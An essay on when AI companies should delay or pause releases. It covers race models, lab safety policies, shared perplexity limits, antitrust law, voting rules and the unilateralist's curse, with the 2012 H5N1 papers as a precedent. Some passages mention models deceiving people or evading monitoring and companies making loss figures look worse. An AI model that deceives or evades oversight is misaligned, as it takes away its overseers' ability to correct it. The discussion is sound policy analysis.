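A company that waits unnecessarily can still release the model next month, but after a mistaken release it can't recall open weights or bring anyone back to life. If a disaster also ended the benefits of AI, *H* would have to include all those future benefits.

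The company can also learn about the model during a delay. Suppose the 2% risk is an average of two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault that makes disaster 20% likely, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. If four weeks of testing were certain to reveal any fault, the company could release a harmless model and hold back a faulty one. Waiting would then remove all 20 units of expected harm, but it would lose 8 units and lead to a longer delay one time in ten.

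Waiting helps only if testers know what to look for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, so researchers could not study how to prevent it. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

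Waiting can also hurt defenders. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a short period in which people can use the best available models to secure critical systems before attackers have equally good ones. He considers this the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. A limited release, such as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, avoids part of the harm to defenders by giving them the model first.

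Finally, some of the risk comes from internal use. If internal use accounts for a quarter of the original 2%, and staff keep using the system as before, delaying the release will not remove those 0.5 percentage points, however long the delay.

The benefits lost by waiting may include lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Holding back one model for four weeks would delay such cures by four weeks at most, and by less if medical researchers already had access to it. Slowing the whole industry for a year could mean far greater losses, so only a much larger reduction in risk would justify it.

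### What does a rival do to the decision?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. In the invented calculation, the problem is milder than a prisoner's dilemma, because a company would choose to wait if it were more than 80% sure its rival would too.

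In a true prisoner's dilemma, the company would release its model even if it knew the rival would wait, because it could take the rival's customers. If those customers were worth 5 more units, the company would lose 13 units by waiting and gain only 10. In the milder case, good evidence that the others are waiting is enough to get companies to wait, but in a prisoner's dilemma there must also be a penalty for going ahead.

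*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how far competition could erode safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, every team gets nothing.

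A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams hate to see each other win. When *e* is 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad for a team as a disaster.

A narrow lead is dangerous even if the leading team would have been careful on its own. In a model of two teams that know each other's abilities, the trailing team can overtake a very careful leader by taking fewer precautions. The leader prevents this by lowering its safety to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, the level at which the other team gains nothing by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

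Surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about their rivals' abilities and their own. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and each one's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own ability, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both abilities, the average gap between them is one third. The winner's safety level then also averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

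A team that doesn't know where it stands gives up safety for only a chance of getting ahead. But a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how little safety it has to give up to take the lead, and the leader then has to respond.

The model is very simple, with one race, one prize, and no laws or contracts, so its percentages are not estimates of real risk. But its main lesson seems sound, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, as one would expect from the model.

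A company's incentive to wait depends heavily on who would suffer from a disaster. Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, assume that teams choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe work, and that only the teams that took the risk lose everything if it goes wrong. Teams share a market in proportion to their speed. If unsafe work is twice as fast, a team that cuts corners against a careful rival takes two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the final prize and the cost of precautions, the team gains only if its risk of losing everything is below 25%. When strangers would bear most of the harm, as in an attack with a biological weapon, a company has less reason to stop cutting corners once the risk passes 25%.

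### How long does withholding help?

One company's caution can protect people only until open-weight models catch up, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

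OpenAI first released Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models' lag in hacking stays the same, they will match Astra's hacking ability in about March or April 2027. Until then, safeguards on Astra and similar models give software makers time to find and repair flaws. After that, keeping the ability from the public would stop fewer attackers but still inconvenience defenders. OpenAI's 27-day delay was much shorter than this lag, but a year's delay would have been longer.

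However, holding back a model may itself lengthen the lag, because some developers catch up by training on the outputs of released models or by copying published methods. Both estimates are also averages over many tests, and an attacker may need only one ability that an open-weight model already has.

Rival companies with closed models can be much closer behind. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so neither could have kept that ability out of the world by stopping its own research. A six-month delay also helps more against some dangers than others. A software company can fix a known flaw in days, while a new vaccine usually takes longer to develop and distribute.

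### Competition in the companies' own policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause on "marginal risk", the risk a company adds to what others are already causing. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

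The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). Its reasoning, like that of the sum above, is that a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can use another model. But if every company had such a clause, they could all weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. Each could truthfully argue that it was adding little to the danger, even though several models with weak safeguards would give attackers more opportunities than one.

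Competition can also affect OpenAI's decisions without a public announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge a change to its requirements, but not to acknowledge when the group decides that the existing requirements are easier to meet because a rival has already released something dangerous.

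Anthropic's policy already had a similar clause when the company weakened its promise to pause in February 2026. In the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In version 3, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promised to delay development, but only if it believed it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

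Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said it could not reach some of the highest levels of security without government help. In place of the old promise, it offered a public plan for safety work and regular risk reports, including the one METR reviewed in October.

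Chris Painter of METR told Time that he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is strong against a long pause by one company whose rivals are close behind, but weaker against a short one. OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks in August and was still at the frontier in November. Version 3 also leaves Anthropic to judge whether both conditions hold. The first probably did by September 2026, since *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. The promise therefore depended on whether Anthropic thought the risk was significant, and Anthropic concluded in its own report that it was low.

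In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He favours a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful methods work and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that a company has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

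Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that leads in order to set a safety example makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He adds that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in first place, which weakens the case for leading.

### Pausing together

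A company's wait would achieve more if its rivals waited too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to arrange this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain work.
3. The developer notifies the other developers, who pause similar work.
4. The developers study the ability and put precautions in place.
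5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract that commits them to pausing, or hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it finds a danger. A government could also require them to pause by law.

Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did in August 2026, which is some evidence against relying on public pressure alone. A contract would be firmer than public pressure, but it would give companies a reason to avoid tests that might halt their work. A company that had fallen behind might also declare a danger in order to stop the leaders. A shared auditor would reduce both problems because it could run the same tests on every company.

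Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* of 6 September did not go as far as this scheme. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

He did not want all research to stop. In his view, progress on alignment has usually come alongside progress on AI in general. Researchers could not monitor a model's chain of thought, for instance, until they had built models that reason in words. If he is right, a pause that stopped all work on new models would reduce risk more slowly than one that let safety research continue.

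In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink pointed out that Pachocki did not say what number would trigger a pause, how long it would last or how it would be enforced. Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI launched Astra, which it described as its most aligned model.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI supplied part of this in two posts in November. The first, by Pachocki, proposed a measure and the idea of "common limits". Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI as a company signed the second, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. Their shared thresholds would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

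Altman and Brockman argued that careful laboratories would otherwise fall behind, and wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the two men did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Pachocki's measure is a model's perplexity after pretraining. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity (the natural logarithm of perplexity) of about 0.69. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He suggested that developers should not cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought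 monitoring.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit. Better methods let companies train a stronger model with the same number of chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow ever stronger models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which a member of METR's staff made this point.

But the figures are not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explained that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models are equally uncertain about a word, but one splits it into two tokens and the other uses one, the first has half the uncertainty per token. Developers could solve this by measuring uncertainty per character on the same text.

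Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss (another form of perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

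Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. If the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

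His additions would fix the proposal's biggest weakness, but each new measure gives companies something else to argue about. A sensible compromise would be for a poor result on any one measure to trigger a review, so that a company could not avoid it by doing well on the others.

Publishing these figures may also increase the danger, because companies learn more about where their rivals stand, and in the race model that knowledge makes a disaster more likely. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would help competitors. But the teams in the model have no way to make an agreement, and real companies can't agree on a limit without measuring their models. Publishing the figures is therefore a reasonable risk if limits follow soon, but a worse one if the companies only exchange data.

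The type of limit also affects who gains from it. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the leading company. A common ceiling would be hardest on that company, because it would reach the ceiling first and the others could catch up, while a common speed limit would preserve its lead. Amodei's principles for legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, so his critics have reason to look closely at how lawmakers would write them.

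### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Competition law is an obstacle to many such agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise by rivals to delay their products might look like an attempt to limit supply, as cartels have long done.

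Lawfare concluded that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. It proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance under which they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Congress could also create a safe harbour for responsible cooperation. Guidance would help but would not bind courts or stop private lawsuits, so a pause that cost customers billions of dollars would probably need a statute.

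Companies can reduce the risk by acting separately. Kaplan said that under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would "individually" adopt common limits. A public promise that each company makes for its own reasons is safer than a contract, but a court might still infer an agreement from the companies' private discussions. Amodei expects that some useful forms of coordination will need the government's support. If the law required the pause, the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves.

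The law is an obstacle, but it doesn't excuse inaction, because each company can lawfully slow its own work, share many safety findings and ask Congress for an exemption.

### How would anyone check?

A company that agreed to a limit would want to know that its rivals were keeping to it. An outside evaluator could measure a model's loss on text the company had never seen, then test the finished model to check whether the company had deliberately made the loss look worse. The evaluator would also have to rule out a hidden training run. Large pretraining runs need so many chips and so much electricity that someone with access to a company's computing records should notice one. Reinforcement learning may be easier to hide among ordinary uses of a model.

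Amodei's plan therefore begins with giving evaluators employee-like access, which he calls the key step in making any promise verifiable. Anthropic has let in a team from METR, but every company in an agreement would have to do the same. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could also check compliance with a shared limit, if the companies agreed on one.

Checking companies in other countries would be much harder. Amodei wants democratic countries to seek agreement with China while keeping their controls on exports of advanced chips. Those controls might slow Chinese developers without their consent, but they give China a reason to distrust the offer. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help them respond to an accident, but it wouldn't let either confirm that the other country's laboratories had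 stopped a training run.

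## What rule should settle disagreement about danger?

People who have the same evidence and nothing to gain can still disagree about whether a release would do more harm than good. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the design and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

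The curse follows from ordinary errors of judgement, even if nobody involved is selfish or biased. A simple calculation shows how large it can be.

### Five judges and one release

Suppose five judges each estimate the value of releasing a model. The true value is −1, so the release would do harm, but nobody knows that. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 unit of the truth. A judge favours release if their estimate is above zero.

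A judge gets this wrong only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. So if any judge can release the model alone, the harmful release happens about 58% of the time.

A majority vote does far better because at least three of the five judges would have to make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. If the judges average their estimates instead, high and low errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the average comes out above zero only about 1% of the time.

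If the release would instead be good, with a true value of +1, and every judge has a veto, then at least one judge wrongly blocks it about 58% of the time, by the same calculation with the signs reversed.

| Rule for a release | Chance of allowing a harmful release (−1) | Chance of blocking a good release (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One judge decides for all | 16% | 16% |
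| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| The average estimate must be above zero | 1% | 1% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Averaging rewards exaggeration, although it looks like the best rule. If four judges score a release at −0.5 and the fifth reports +3 to get it approved, the average is +0.2 and the release goes ahead. A majority vote would stop it. A panel could use the average as a check on the vote, and talk further if the two lead to different decisions.

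OpenAI's normal procedure, in which the chief executive decides after hearing advice, is closest to the second row. Bostrom and colleagues considered a deliberately silly version, in which the tallest person decides. Even that rule removes the curse, since only one person's error counts, but it gives no protection if that person is biased. Several companies with similar models fit the top row much better, because any of them can release without asking the others.

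### Can people correct for the curse themselves?

A judge who knows about the curse can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Sensible bidders at auctions similarly offer less than their own estimate of an item's worth, because the winner is usually the person who has most overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate a judge should require before acting if the errors are as above and the true values of proposals also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two judges, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise objects to the assumption that the curse afflicts everyone who can act alone, even those who allow for it.

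An AI company should treat its rivals' restraint as evidence of danger. If four other companies have held back a similar capability, the fifth should suspect that it has underestimated the danger. But the others may have held back because they were short of chips, so the fifth would need to know their reasons.

Bostrom and colleagues also propose that people who disagree with the group should still defer to it when they act, or "comply in action, defy in thought". An obvious objection is that a lot of progress has come from people who refused to comply. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the result of an imaginary vote depends on who gets to vote. Many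 members of the public, for example, would have sided with Ellsberg.

That reply only partly works, because anyone who wants to act alone can imagine an electorate that would agree. For AI, it is more useful to ask what the dissenter's action would make irreversible. If an employee takes a warning to a regulator, others can still decide that the warning is mistaken, but nobody can recall a model's weights once an employee has posted them online.

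*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. They have less reason to mention that the calculation counts equally against vetoes.

### When the judges share a mistake

All these figures assume that the judges err independently, but judges who read the same test report will share any error in it. If half of the variance in each judge's error comes from a shared source, the average of five estimates is wrong about 10% of the time instead of 1%. Even with thousands of judges, the average would be wrong about 8% of the time, because averaging cancels only the errors that judges don't share.

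Shared incentives are worse. Suppose all five judges own stock in the company, and each therefore overestimates the value of a release by 1.5 units. A harmful release with a true value of −1 now looks like +0.5 to a typical judge. Each judge favours it about 69% of the time, but the average of their five estimates is positive about 87% of the time. Consulting more people makes the mistake more likely because averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes cancel the bias.

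Five reviewers from the same company, with the same data and similar shareholdings, may be little more useful than one. A company would gain more by replacing two of them with people who ran their own tests and have no financial stake than by adding ten colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. They also warn that the voters may be a skewed sample. People who think a capability is too dangerous to build don't become able to build it, so they are missing from any vote among those who can.

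### The bird flu papers

In 2011, a US advisory board had to settle such a disagreement. Two teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that is often deadly in people, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. Kawaoka's team had put a gene from H5N1 into an H1N1 flu virus, and the hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The teams had submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*.

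The experiments answered the important question of whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, but they also gave other people a method for making such a virus. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, advised the journals to publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board was unanimous, according to the blog post *ScienceInsider: A Flawed Flu Papers Process?* (2012).

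The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's, it voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) lists what was new: revised manuscripts, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. The majority now thought that:

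- the papers did not give enough information for anyone to misuse them soon, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air
- knowing the mutations might help health officials to spot dangerous strains
- other countries might stop sharing flu data if the United States appeared to be hiding results that mattered to public health

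The minority disagreed with the first point about Fouchier's paper. They thought his altered virus spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original. They also doubted that health officials could soon use knowledge of the mutations, since surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

The board's original compromise had also become unworkable, because it depended on a secure way to give the withheld details to scientists and officials who needed them. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported that later discussions led to the conclusion that nobody could create one quickly, if at all. Withholding the details from terrorists would therefore have meant withholding them from most flu researchers too.

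The result of the 18-person vote on Fouchier's paper depended on the voting rule. The paper passed under a simple majority and would have just passed under a two-thirds rule. It would have failed if the board had required three quarters or given each member a veto.

### Was the second vote fair?

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, did not think so. In a letter that leaked in April, he wrote that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the result. The NIH organised the meeting and had also funded the research, as Collins's *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) noted. Osterholm added that the specialists who told the board how hard the work would be to copy did the same kind of research, so the decision would affect them. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for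 board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarised the letter. Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP's news, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* also reported the charge for *Nature*.

Amy Patterson of NIH rejected it point by point. She replied that the board had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that her office had found no comments from Osterholm. He had also presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. She added that the board's members were experts chosen for their ability to be impartial.

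Patterson's reply makes a deliberate plot look unlikely, and Osterholm had said he was not alleging a sinister motive. The reply is less convincing about the specialists. If all 18 members relied on the same few specialists to tell them how easily someone could repeat the experiment, those specialists' errors would have affected every vote, and the size of the majority would be weaker evidence than it seems.

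### From a funding pause to a ban

Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped this type of experiment. They announced a 60-day halt in January 2012, but it lasted a year and ended when 40 of them declared it over, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research (work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities) after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). The pause covered research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It ended on 19 December 2017, when a new system of review before funding replaced it (NIH, 2017, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause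 for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*).

The government meant its pause on funding gain-of-function research to be temporary, but it lasted more than three years, according to Chemistry World's *NIH resumes funding for research to create more dangerous pathogens*. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that NIH kept assessing and funding some gain-of-function experiments during the pause. The pause did not settle the argument, and critics still doubted that the benefits of the research outweighed the danger.

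The government has since changed the rules several times. A policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order that month superseded it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026.

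The policy forbids federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Projects that might fit that category can get funding only after an independent body reviews them and finds that they don't. The body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, should normally answer within 90 days and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even if it involves designing new forms of a pathogen, but a plan to make the pathogen in a laboratory is not.

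Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials have flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until agencies set up the review body and publish guidance. The deadlines were 18 October for the review body and mid-November for the guidance. If an agency is slow, even a safe project can stay paused longer. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a broader objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which argues that the banned categories are so wide that the policy will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks.

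### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The flu dispute resembles the decisions at AI companies in several ways. Well-informed people looked at the same evidence and disagreed about how much it would help an attacker. Publication was irreversible, and two teams had reached similar results separately, so one team's silence would not have kept the findings secret. The board complained that it was involved too late, and wanted reviewers to identify dangerous research early instead of when a manuscript was ready. That is also a good argument against leaving an AI safety review until just before a launch.

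The most important difference is that the board's members did not work for the people or institutions that gained from publication. Fouchier, Kawaoka, their universities and the journals could not dismiss a member or reward one with shares. Osterholm still complained about the specialists' interests. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's members and the reviewers of training runs are all employees. If an AI company copied the board's voting procedure but filled the seats with its own managers, they could vote like the panel of five stockholders, where a majority would approve the harmful release about 83% of the time.

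The US government could also control the research easily because it paid for much of it. A laboratory that breaks the new policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. That penalty would have little effect on a company that raises its money from investors and customers.

AI companies can easily create the compromise that the flu board of 2012 lacked, by letting chosen defenders use a model without giving them the weights. They can't do this with a finding such as the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, so for results of that type they are in much the same position as the board.

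### One to stop, several to start

The 2026 policy sets different rules for stopping and starting a project. A lead scientist who finds that a project may have become dangerous must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Before a potentially dangerous project can start, the scientist must describe the risks in writing, the institution must certify the application, and the independent body must review it.

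OpenAI has similar rules for training. Any one of several senior reviewers can stop a run, and staff must pause the work if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. In the model, three reviewers with vetoes would let through only 0.4% of harmful runs, but they would also block 40% of good ones. That is far too many if a veto is final, but acceptable if it only stops the work for a week or two while a larger group looks at the evidence.

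A rule that lets any one of five judges stop a release until they take a majority vote would delay 58% of good releases but block only 3%. If every release goes to a vote anyway, voting straight away is better, because the delay gains nothing. But in a real company most steps never come to a vote, so a single engineer's stop forces one and gives people time to run another test.

In a company with a launch date, staff seem more likely to stop work too rarely than too often, because colleagues can see what the company loses when a run is stopped but not the accident the stop may have prevented. Some staff might still stop work too readily, for instance to avoid blame. The company could count the stops each year and how many a later review upheld. If reviewers upheld every one, staff were probably waiting until they were certain before stopping work.

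Requiring several people to approve a launch is useful only if they could object for different reasons. At least one should have no financial interest in the launch, and at least one should have seen the raw test results.

### Stops that expire

A pause with no end date can continue because nobody acts to end it. American microbiologists avoided this in 1974 by agreeing to halt experiments that combined DNA from different organisms only until they could meet to discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming, less than a year after they had stopped. The pauses in flu research of 2012 and 2014 had no such meeting set in advance and lasted much longer than planned.

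If a stop expires unless a panel renews it, as with the 60-day veto suggested for a safety board, those who want to extend the stop have to explain what they are waiting for. The countdown should pause while the company owes the panel evidence. Otherwise, the company could wait for the stop to expire without providing it.

What happens when a pause expires should depend on what was paused. If a pause on internal deployment expires, the company can resume under monitoring and stop again if something goes wrong. If a pause on publishing a method or a model's weights expires, the company should have to hold a new vote before going ahead. OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 was tied to confidence in new safeguards and had no date. Adding a review date would have been little burden for the company and would have given outsiders something to check.

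Voting repeatedly on the same release raises the risk of wrongly approving it. A majority vote of five judges wrongly approves a harmful release about 3% of the time. If executives could bring back a rejected release every month, and the judges made fresh errors each time, it would get through at least once in ten votes about 27% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the same people would repeat many of their old errors, but one favourable vote would still be enough for release. A rejected release should therefore return only with new evidence. The flu board met this condition because its second vote was on revised papers and new data.

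### Putting dissent in writing

The flu board published its vote on each paper and several paragraphs on why the minority disagreed. Readers can see that the two sides disagreed about whether Fouchier's virus was both lethal and able to spread through the air, a factual question that further experiments could help settle. If the board had published only its recommendation, outsiders might have assumed that everyone agreed, or that the dissenters just cared less about science.

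AI companies don't publish votes of this kind. OpenAI has introduced dissent reports for training runs, but outsiders can't read them. A company could publish how many people voted for and against a launch, with a short summary of the minority's reasons that leaves out anything that would help an attacker.

Reviewers should write down their estimates and reasons before they talk, then record any changes afterwards. If a chief scientist speaks first, the others may move towards that view, making their estimates less independent. After a few years, the company could compare the estimates with what happened and learn whose judgement to trust.

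A written record may also make people too cautious, because they don't want to be on file as having approved a release that led to disaster. Recording the reasons for delay in the same detail would help, since reviewers would also have to account for blocking a harmless model.

### How much agreement does an irreversible step need?

In the table of voting rules, requiring four of five votes to approve a release, instead of three, cuts the chance of allowing a harmful release by about 2.8 percentage points but raises the chance of blocking a good one by about 15 points. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, this change is worthwhile when a wrong release does more than about five times as much damage as a wrong refusal. Requiring all five votes instead of four is worthwhile only if a wrong release does at least about 150 times as much damage.

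Most proposals that reach a vote are probably good, since companies drop many bad ideas earlier. If nine in ten are good, a wrong release must be about 48 times as bad as a wrong refusal, rather than about five times, to justify a four-fifths rule over a majority. So a majority is enough for a release that the company can withdraw, at least if withdrawing it would prevent most of the harm. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon could easily be more than 48 times as bad as wrongly keeping them private, so a four-fifths rule is reasonable there. Requiring unanimity would give every reviewer a permanent veto, including one who would never approve anything.

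A company could get round a strict rule by dividing an irreversible step into small ones. Osterholm saw this problem in 2012, after Fouchier told the board he had found another mutation, not in the paper under review, that helped the virus to spread. Osterholm asked how the board would judge the next, "incrementally changed manuscript". GPT-2's staged release had the same weakness. Reviewers should compare each new paper or model with what the public had before the series began, rather than with the last one.
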